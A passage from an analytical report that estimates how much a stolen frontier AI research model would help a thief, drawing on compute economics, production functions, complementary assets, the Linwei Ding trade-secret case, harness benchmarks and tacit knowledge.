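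METR's central figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a lab's pace comes from its models. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without this extra help from AI, the lab would progress at about 1.2, so the help makes it about 1.6 times as fast. The outside firm in the earlier example makes only four months' worth of the lab's progress in a year. If a copy of the model also made that firm 1.6 times as fast, the firm would make 6.4 months' worth and close 30 per cent of the gap.

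The true share could well be lower. The calculation assumes the firm had no comparable AI before the theft, but a firm that already used the best public models would gain less. It also assumes the copy helps the firm as much as it helps the lab, although the firm may lack the compute to test what the model proposes. But the share could also grow. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

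Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redacted information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore believes that some of its know-how would help a rival even without the weights. This is consistent with either view of a stolen model, because the weights may or may not contain the same know-how.

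### Which tasks a copy could take over

How much research a model can do depends on the task, so no single percentage can describe it. Epoch AI divides a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The results so far suggest that a copy would be most useful for work that a program can check: making code faster, writing and debugging experiments, running evaluations and watching training runs for known signs of trouble. This work relies mainly on general skill, and the holder's own code and data can supply the context.

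A copy would need supervision from good researchers, though they wouldn't have to be the lab's own. Someone has to notice when the model has rerun an experiment until it got a good result by chance, or when its new method is an old one under another name. Any experienced machine learning team could do this. A rival developer already has such a team, but a criminal group would probably have to hire one.

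Other decisions depend on knowing a particular project. They include which question to pursue next, whether a surprising result contradicts one from last year, and whether an answer is the one the project needed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. A thief who wanted to carry on the lab's research would lack the people who make those decisions. But a rival developer would be more likely to use the copy on its own projects, which its staff know well. The lack of project knowledge therefore handicaps a newcomer much more than an established competitor.

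Nearly all of this evidence comes from well-equipped organisations. The agents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had their company's chips, software and records, and colleagues who could correct them. METR and Epoch are much smaller, but they also have skilled staff and money for computing. Nobody appears to have published a trial in a poorly equipped group, and Epoch's experiment, which left two models to work alone on a modest budget, produced some of the weakest results. The same model would therefore probably succeed less often for a thief than it did in the labs. The labs' success rates are also going out of date quickly, as OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

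## How far does a shortage of compute hold back someone with a copy?

Whoever holds a stolen research model needs chips to run the model (inference compute) and chips to run the experiments it proposes (experiment compute). With too little inference compute, the holder can run only a few agents or must cut their reasoning short. With too little experiment compute, the agents produce more ideas than they can test. The same chips can usually do either job, so using more of them to run agents leaves fewer for experiments.

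### The cost of running the agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

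A thief could manage on much less compute. Twenty people who each used $600 of inference a day would spend about $3 million in a working year, or $35 million if they each used $7,000 a day. Those sums include the seller's profit margin, which someone running a stolen copy on rented chips would not pay.

A better model also gets more out of each chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a term for the model's capability. The estimates it uses imply that one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. For a thief, a copy 8 to 15 points better than its old model would therefore be worth as much as ten times the inference compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in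 February 2025. The estimates combine two older studies that used different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. They also measure the thief's gain over its own past, not over the lab, which has the same model and many more chips to run it on.

### How labs divide their compute

Experiments have been a larger expense than inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of this R&D spending went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch took the totals from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the last quarter. It estimated the cost of the final runs from the likely size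 of the models and clusters.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was due to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by then R&D and inference used roughly equal shares of its chips. There appears to be no newer estimate of how OpenAI divides its R&D compute between experiments and final training runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

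Agents now draw on the same budget as experiments. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the current share could still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share from any lab, and assume that spending on such inference remains low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

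A thief has the advantage of having no customers to serve, so it could put all its compute into research. With a tenth of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, it would have about a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute. But training a successor would quickly use up that advantage. On the 2024 figures, someone with a tenth of OpenAI's R&D budget who tried to match OpenAI's final training runs would have nothing left for experiments.

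### What a tenth of the compute would produce

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common one is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s.

Here Y is research output, L is research labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If s is high, researchers with few chips can compensate by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If s is near zero, each idea needs its own run, and extra thinking does not help.

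We can measure everything relative to the lab, so that the lab has L = 1, K = 1 and Y = 1. Suppose a thief has as much research labour as the lab but a tenth of its experiment compute, and a is 0.5. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, and the thief's output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), or 0.18 of the lab's. If s is 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a), and the thief's output is the square root of 0.1, or 0.32 of the lab's.

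This calculation takes the thief's labour as given, but a stolen model's labour also runs on compute, so a thief with few chips has few agents. The table adds two cases. In the first, agents supply half of the lab's labour, and the thief has as many human researchers as the lab but a tenth of the agents, so L is 0.55. In the second, agents do all the work, and L is 0.1.

| Elasticity of substitution, s | Thief has all the lab's labour (L = 1) | Half the labour is AI (L = 0.55) | All the labour is AI (L = 0.1) |
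|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| No substitution | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Every entry in the last column is the same because a tenth of both inputs gives a tenth of the output, whatever s is. The more completely a model can replace researchers, the more a copy is worth, but the more the holder's output depends on its supply of chips, which is awkward for the portability view.

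Two of the simplifications matter, and they bias the results in opposite directions. Setting a to 0.5 probably overstates what the thief could do. If a lab spends its money efficiently, a should equal labour's share of its research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With a at one third, the 0.32 in the first column falls to 0.22.

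However, the formula measures research effort, and discoveries may not rise in proportion to effort, because large teams duplicate work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows for this by raising effort to a power no greater than 1. If that power were 0.5, a tenth of the lab's effort would yield about a third of its progress.

### Can labour replace compute?

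For a thief with plenty of human researchers, the effect of a compute shortage depends heavily on s, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With a tenth of the lab's experiment compute, the thief could match the lab's output with 2.8 times the lab's labour if s = 2, but would need ten times as much if s = 1. At s = 0.5 it could never catch up, since even unlimited labour would raise its output only from 18% of the lab's to 20%.

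Earlier work often assumed a value for s. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a 2022 paper, took it to be 1, for example. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms keep their costs down, a rise in wages relative to the price of compute should lead them to use more compute per employee, and s measures how strongly they respond. If s is 2, a 1 per cent rise in relative wages leads to about 2 per cent more compute per employee.

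Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of s from the same 27 yearly observations, depending on how they measured K. With K as raw computing power, s was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. With K as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its largest models, s was −0.10. A negative s is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an s of zero would mean that labour and compute can't substitute for each other.

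The disagreement is over how to measure the price of compute. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single calculation fell steeply relative to wages, so by that measure labs were using compute in place of researchers' work. But the largest models grew faster than calculations became cheaper, so one experiment at nearly full scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that measure, labs spent relatively more on compute even as its price rose, so they probably cannot do without it.

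Neither estimate is firm enough to rely on. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this practically fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which could badly distort the lower estimate. The higher estimate uses better data but fails a check. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely.

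Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get and compare the results. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Until someone does one of these, every value in the table's first column remains possible. A thief who relies mainly on the copy for labour faces much less uncertainty, because its output stays close to a tenth in any case.

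A copy does not yet look able to overcome the shortage by improving itself. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more agents and train better models, which could then find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would speed up without extra staff or chips if each additional point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic staff said that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an exaggeration, and even that figure implies a gain of only about 9 per cent a point since early 2025. However, the calculation is very rough, and the gain per point seems to be rising.

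### Methods that pay off only at scale

A thief might also settle for smaller models. If the thief has a tenth of the lab's research compute and trains models at a tenth of the lab's scale, it can run as many experiments close to the size of its own largest models as the lab can with its own, since each experiment uses a tenth of the compute. How well this works depends on whether good methods are equally good at every scale.

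Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present evidence that the most important algorithmic improvements don't save the same proportion of compute at every model size. They trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade, and measured how much more compute the old method needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute, and about the same proportion at each size they tried.

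The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved more compute at larger scales. It needed about an eighth of the compute that its predecessor, the LSTM, needed to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold saving. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data, added another 3.7-fold saving.

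Those two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total gain was 3,360-fold for a developer at the frontier, but may have been only 20-fold for someone training on about a millionth of that compute.

Those figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million weights, and small differences in the LSTM's measured performance could change them a good deal. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which labs have relied on heavily since. An earlier analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that scale-dependent gains of this kind were negligible.

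Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scales, and illustrate what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula. Let A be the quality of a developer's algorithms and T its training compute. Researchers usually assume that effective compute is A × T, so a thief with the lab's algorithms and a tenth of its training compute would have a tenth of its effective compute. In the extreme formula, any A above T adds nothing. If the lab has 100 of each, its effective compute is 100 × 100, or 10,000. The thief has the same A but a T of 10, so its effective compute is 10 × 10, or 100, a hundredth of the lab's.

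They offer another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found methods that suit large scales because they were expanding and had little reason to look for others. In that case, a thief with few chips could use the stolen model to look for small-scale methods, where easy discoveries may remain. Those discoveries would help the thief make good use of its chips, but the lab's know-how covers such problems least well.

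### What past discoveries needed

Inventing a method can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in one server. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though testing some of these required many chips at once.

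The original transformer paper is in Barnett's catalogue. All of its training took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a server with eight H100s could repeat in less than ten hours. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with a 352-fold saving. Its inventors could therefore build and test it with little compute, but most of its value went to developers who later used it on a far larger scale. A thief who had such a method would be in a similar position to the readers of that paper, who all had the idea, though only some had enough compute to exploit it.

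Barnett's figures also understate how much compute research takes. He counted only the experiments that appeared in papers about successful methods, and left out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helped in larger models. Testing in larger models may be essential. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in small tests, so researchers with few chips may discard it.

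Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that if this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which would keep those chips running continuously for roughly a month. A small group could not afford this, but a mid-sized company easily could.

### Experiments a thief could skip

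Supporters of the portability view reply that the lab has already run its experiments, so a thief who knows the results doesn't need to repeat them. Denain and Wu make the same point about competitors in general: if most of the money goes on finding out what works, someone who learns the answer could get the same result for a fraction of the cost. A developer that could have skipped all of OpenAI's exploration in 2024 would have saved 90 per cent of the R&D compute.

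The production function gives an idea of how smaller savings would affect output. If stolen know-how lets a thief skip half of its experiments, a tenth of the lab's experiment compute does the work of a fifth. With all the lab's labour and s = 1, the thief's output rises from 0.32 of the lab's to 0.45. It would have to skip nine experiments in ten to match the lab's output. If the thief's labour is all AI, skipping half of the experiments raises its output only from 0.10 to about 0.14, because it still has too few chips to run its agents.

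Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving in real companies. Developers that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so should use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6 per cent against OpenAI's 9.6 per cent. It may also have learned from a leader, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share, at 12.3 per cent, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, although that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments for those models from the total.

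These figures don't clearly show a saving, and three companies would be too few to settle the matter even if they did. As far as anyone knows, neither MiniMax nor Z.ai had a model trained on a competitor's experiment records. They relied on published papers, rumours and the answers of public models. Someone with better information might save much more.

The saving would probably still be partial. The model may have lost many of the lab's results in training, especially the failures, and the thief would have to test whatever the model recalled, in case it had made something up. These tests would take some compute, though much less than searching from scratch. In Epoch's experiment, Claude Fable 5 fell short of SDPO's results even when it had the paper.

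The saving also runs out, because it covers only questions the lab had answered by the time of the theft. Knowledge of how to experiment with little compute, such as which small tests reliably predict the behaviour of large models, would last longer, because a thief could use it for as long as the predictions held.

### Who has the chips

The leading American developers' compute is the standard for judging a thief's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each developer was using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

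| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Any of these companies could run a competitor's model on a large scale. Even the smallest has about a third of OpenAI's compute.

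Of the two Chinese developers with published accounts, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Those sums are about 1.6 and 2.4 per cent of the $9 billion projected for OpenAI in 2025. At typical rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, MiniMax's budget would pay for 5,000 to 11,000 H100s running all year, and Z.ai's for 8,000 to 16,000. Both could afford the kind of experiment that Barnett expects to be typical in 2028, but neither could come close to the leaders' volume of experiments or the size of their training runs. With 2 per cent of a lab's experiment compute and all of its labour, a developer would produce 14 per cent of the lab's output if s is 1, and 4 per cent if s is 0.5.

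MiniMax and Z.ai are among China's smaller developers, so their budgets are weak evidence of how much compute China's largest technology companies have, or how much the Chinese state could assemble from several firms' chips. Public estimates for states are scarce, and Epoch's figures are for companies. Barnett judged in 2025 that American export controls on chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already had enough hardware for it. His evidence supports this for inventing methods, but provides little information about training frontier models with those methods.

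A rich state could afford the compute. Renting the equivalent of a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 174,000 H100-equivalents, would cost $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year at the same prices. That many chips exist outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working supply at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers probably used less than half of it. Acquiring so many chips quickly and quietly would be harder, particularly if export controls applied to the state. Rents had risen about 30 per cent by May 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity.

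A criminal group could do much less. It could rent a few servers, run some agents and perhaps reproduce small experiments, but a research programme like MiniMax's would cost it well over $100 million a year. It would do better to sell the copy to someone with more chips.

A thief would also have to keep adding compute to keep pace with the lab. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times what it spent the year before. If its computing power quadrupled again, a thief who started the year with a tenth as much and added nothing would end it with a fortieth as much.

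## What do infrastructure, data pipelines and tools add to the weights?

Chips are useful for research only when there is software to keep them running and data to train on. A frontier lab has programs that spread one training run over thousands of chips, pipelines that turn raw text into training data, collections of practice tasks and tests, records of how people use its products, and harnesses that turn models into agents. A copy of the weights includes none of these. A thief would need the originals or substitutes, but might be able to steal most of the originals too, or have the model rebuild them.

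### Teece's complementary assets

The complementary-assets view takes its name from the work of the economist David Teece. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), Teece asked why firms often earn little from their inventions. An invention makes money only in combination with what he called complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. When the invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets.

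*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of the article, opens with the CAT scanner. A researcher at the British company EMI developed the scanner, and EMI introduced it to the United States in 1973. EMI had lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

Teece's argument implies that stolen weights are worth most to a thief who already has the other assets, such as a rival developer. A rival with better infrastructure than the lab could get more out of the model than the lab does, as EMI's competitors did with the CT scanner.

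Some complementary assets are generic, meaning that nobody has to adapt them to the invention, such as the equipment in a running-shoe factory. Others are cospecialised, meaning that they and the invention depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and its special repair shops did. Teece treats generic equipment as almost always available, but AI chips are scarce even though they can run anybody's model. His theory is about profits from products, so it applies to research only by analogy.

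The table lists the lab's main technical assets apart from chips. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which agents rebuilt such systems from scratch, so the last column is a judgement.

| Asset | What it does for research | Can a thief copy it as files? | Could agents rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster software and fault recovery | Assigns jobs to chips and restarts runs after failures | Yes, but it may assume the lab's hardware | Partly, as full testing needs a large cluster |
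| Training code | Splits a model across chips and adjusts its weights | Yes, but it may assume the lab's hardware | Largely, starting from open-source software |
| Data collection and filtering | Determines what the model learns from | The code easily, the dataset less so | The code, but not licensed or private data |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Provide practice tasks with automatic grading | Yes | Many of them, with human checks |
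| Evaluation suites | Show whether a change helped | Yes | Routine tests, but not yet good new ones |
| Usage data | Shows where models fail real users | Past records only | No |
| Harness | Gives the model tools, memory and instructions | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping a large training run going

In a large training run, thousands of chips process each batch of data together and combine their results before moving on. If one chip or cable fails, the whole run usually stops. The recovery software then has to find the fault, bring in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the weights, losing any work done since that save.

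These interruptions waste a larger share of a run in a larger cluster. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average, and each failure wastes half an hour in repeated work and restarting. With 2,000 chips, something fails every 22 hours, and the run loses about 2 per cent of its time. With 20,000 chips, something fails every 2.2 hours, and the loss is 23 per cent. Software that cut the time lost per failure to five minutes would reduce that loss to 4 per cent, which is equivalent to adding a quarter more chips. The owner of 2,000 chips would gain only about 2 per cent from the same software.

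A thief with a small cluster therefore has little need for the lab's recovery software, and a rival with a large cluster must already have something similar. The software would be most valuable to a newcomer that suddenly acquired a large number of chips, such as a state starting its own programme.

Training code is easier to replace, since open-source software such as PyTorch already does the basic work. The lab's own version may use its particular chips more efficiently. Agents could help close that gap, although OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks in a similar area, writing code to run and serve models. But speed is easy to measure, so agents can make many attempts and keep the fastest. They would have more trouble with faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together, because nobody can reproduce those on a few servers.

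### The files that Linwei Ding took from Google

One theft of infrastructure know-how has gone through the courts. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the platform that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) calls the platform's cluster management system its "brain" because it prioritises tasks and assigns them to the hardware. According to the indictment, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. By then he had founded Zhisuan, a start-up in China that proposed to build a cluster management system. Zhisuan wrote of Google's platform in one document, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

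The files covered Google's custom chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). A prosecutor told the jury that expert witnesses had said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years. The defence replied that he never used, shared or tried to sell the documents. It added that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and that patents had already made some of the information public, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported.

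In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has also sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former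 Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case supports part of each view. Ding's plan for a company relied on know-how about infrastructure, not a stolen model, so the complementary-assets view is right that such know-how is valuable on its own. But he could carry it off as documents. The government counted 1,255 of them, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. At 400 tokens a page, that is about 22 megabytes of text, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of a model with a trillion weights. Teece had argued decades earlier that written knowledge is easier to pass on than tacit knowledge, and so more exposed to industrial espionage.

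There is no sign that anyone built a supercomputer from the documents, so the case does not show how far they would have taken Ding, and the experts' testimony was a prediction. Ding had also worked on Google's platform for several years, and a stranger with the same files would have understood less. Some of the designs were for chips that a start-up would have had to pay someone to manufacture. A capable research model would make such documents more useful, however, because it could read every page and draft the software they describe.

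### Data, practice tasks and tests

A data pipeline gathers text, removes duplicates and junk, and sets the proportions of what remains. At four bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes, 30 times as much as a trillion-weight model, so copying it would take longer and be harder to hide. A thief may not need the dataset, because the code and the list of proportions are small and much of the raw text is on the public web. Only licensed archives, private records and material that the lab paid experts to write would be hard to collect again.

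The stolen model can also replace part of the data pipeline. It can grade web pages for quality, rewrite them or produce new examples. Anthropic's staff already use their unreleased Model 2 to generate data. Someone who has the weights can generate as much data as their chips allow, without the distiller's risk that the model's developer will notice and cut them off.

A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, a workspace and a program that grades the result. Agents should be able to write many of these because the work is mostly programming, but small mistakes can do a lot of damage. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed. In training, a fault like that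 could penalise a correct solution and teach the model to avoid it. A lab that has used its environments for a year will have found and fixed many such faults. The fixes are in the code, so a thief who copied the environments would get them too.

Evaluation suites are equally easy to copy but go out of date, as some of Anthropic's tests of AI research already have. METR's experience suggests that models cannot yet design good replacements. A thief without good researchers could therefore use the lab's tests for a while, then find it harder and harder to tell whether its models were improving.

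### The harness

Researchers can measure the effect of a harness more easily than that of any other asset here, because they can keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for fixing bugs in real software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports results for eight models in four harnesses on long tasks involving several languages.

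| Model | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Software faults | 23.2% | 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software faults | 33.6% | 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software faults | 76.8% | 77.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
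| Claude Opus 4.8 | Long multilingual tasks | 69.8% | 92.3% | *PolyWorkBench* |
| GLM-5.1 | Long multilingual tasks | 78.1% | 79.0% | *PolyWorkBench* |

Opus 4.5 shows a wide gap again on the harder tasks, even though the scores for software faults might suggest that better models depend less on the harness. Starace (2026) tested this idea in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using questions that require several steps and tools. He had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but on the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model he tested gained the most from a more structured harness. The choice of harness changed that model's accuracy on those questions by up to 28 percentage points.

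A good harness is therefore worth having, but it is also easy to obtain. Opus 4.5's lower score on software faults comes from mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of code. With a much more elaborate open-source system, the model scores less than one point higher. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* estimates that developers' own harnesses give them an advantage of only 2 to 4 per cent over the best open-source results.

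A lab's harness would be harder to replace if the lab had trained its model to work inside it, making the two cospecialised in Teece's sense. Opus 4.8 fits this pattern, since it did best in Anthropic's Claude Code and worst in OpenAI's Codex. But GPT-5.5 did best in a harness called Hermes rather than in Codex, and one of the Chinese Qwen models also did best in Claude Code. Training may tie some models to their makers' harnesses, but these results are weak evidence that it usually does.

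The harness can affect how many tokens a model uses more than how often it succeeds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a smaller effect on tokens, which also varied by model. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. A wasteful harness would most hurt a thief with few chips, since doubling the tokens per task halves the number of tasks the chips can handle.

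None of these comparisons includes a lab's internal research harness, which may be connected to its computing cluster and experiment log. A thief could write similar software quickly, but would have no comparable cluster or log to connect it to.

### Taking the code along with the weights

An intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to take the code, documents and logs. If so, keeping most of the assets in the first table outside the weights does not protect the lab.

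The code and documents are often easier to steal than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its know-how is spread across many machines, messages and people. They give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels but its insights only at the second. An attacker capable of stealing that organisation's weights could probably steal much of its code too.

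However, a complete set is hard to gather because the parts are scattered. Each additional system the intruder enters gives the lab another chance to notice. Access to the weights may also not give access to the rest, because a server that runs a finished model needs the weights and some serving code, but not the training code, the data pipeline or the experiment log. Ding had access to infrastructure instead. All seven categories of trade secret in his case concerned the hardware and software of data centres, and none concerned a model's weights.

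Copied code may also fail to run, because programs at a large company call on many other internal services. A thief who has only some of those services must write replacements for the rest. Agents are well suited to this work because they can use error messages to find what is missing, so even incomplete stolen code is a better starting point for them than no code.

How much the objection matters depends on what the thief can copy. A state agency with months of undetected access could plausibly collect the weights and most of the code. Someone who copied the weights once, from a single server, would have to rebuild the infrastructure, data pipelines and tools or already have their own. In both cases the thief has to spend time and effort replacing the missing software, but its absence does not permanently limit their research.

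### Assets that nobody can copy

A thief who copies every file in the company gains no chips or electricity. The power supply for a new data centre may take years to arrange, though anyone who rents chips gets the power with them. Stolen software can loosen these limits slightly by getting more work out of each chip.

Live user data is harder to classify. A thief can copy the existing records of what people asked a model and which answers they rejected, but only the lab can go on asking its users new questions. Google, for example, could test its customised Gemini against the standard one on its own developers' work. A thief with the same two models but no users could not run that comparison.

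No published figure shows how much live user data contributes to a lab's progress. It probably matters less for a research model than for a consumer product, because a research model's users are researchers. A rival developer with a few hundred researchers would begin collecting its own data as soon as they started using the copied model.

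## Can know-how held by people and organisations be copied at all?

A lab's staff know a lot that isn't in its files. An experienced researcher may sense within an hour that a training run is going wrong, or know whose results need a second look. The complementary-assets view relies heavily on this kind of knowledge, because a thief cannot download it. Scholars were studying how such knowledge spreads long before language models existed. In the cases they describe, people who worked from documents alone usually struggled, but many eventually succeeded.

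### Skills, routines and the capacity to learn

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A physicist can state how sharply a rider must turn to stay upright at a given speed and lean, but few cyclists know the rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Polanyi also had a political motive. He opposed state planning of science, and no government could possess knowledge this personal.

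Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended the idea to firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that much of what a firm can do lies in its routines, regular ways of working in which each person knows their own part and how to respond to the others. The firm preserves a routine by carrying it out, and nobody has to understand the whole. When it opens a second factory, it can use the first as a template and go back to it whenever something goes wrong, but an outside imitator has no such template. Nelson and Winter also saw a routine as a truce between people with different interests, who have stopped arguing about who decides what. The way an AI lab's teams share chips is probably a routine of this sort. An organisation that stole the written rules would still have to settle the same arguments among its own staff.

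In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows, so a firm that does its own research also becomes better at using other people's.

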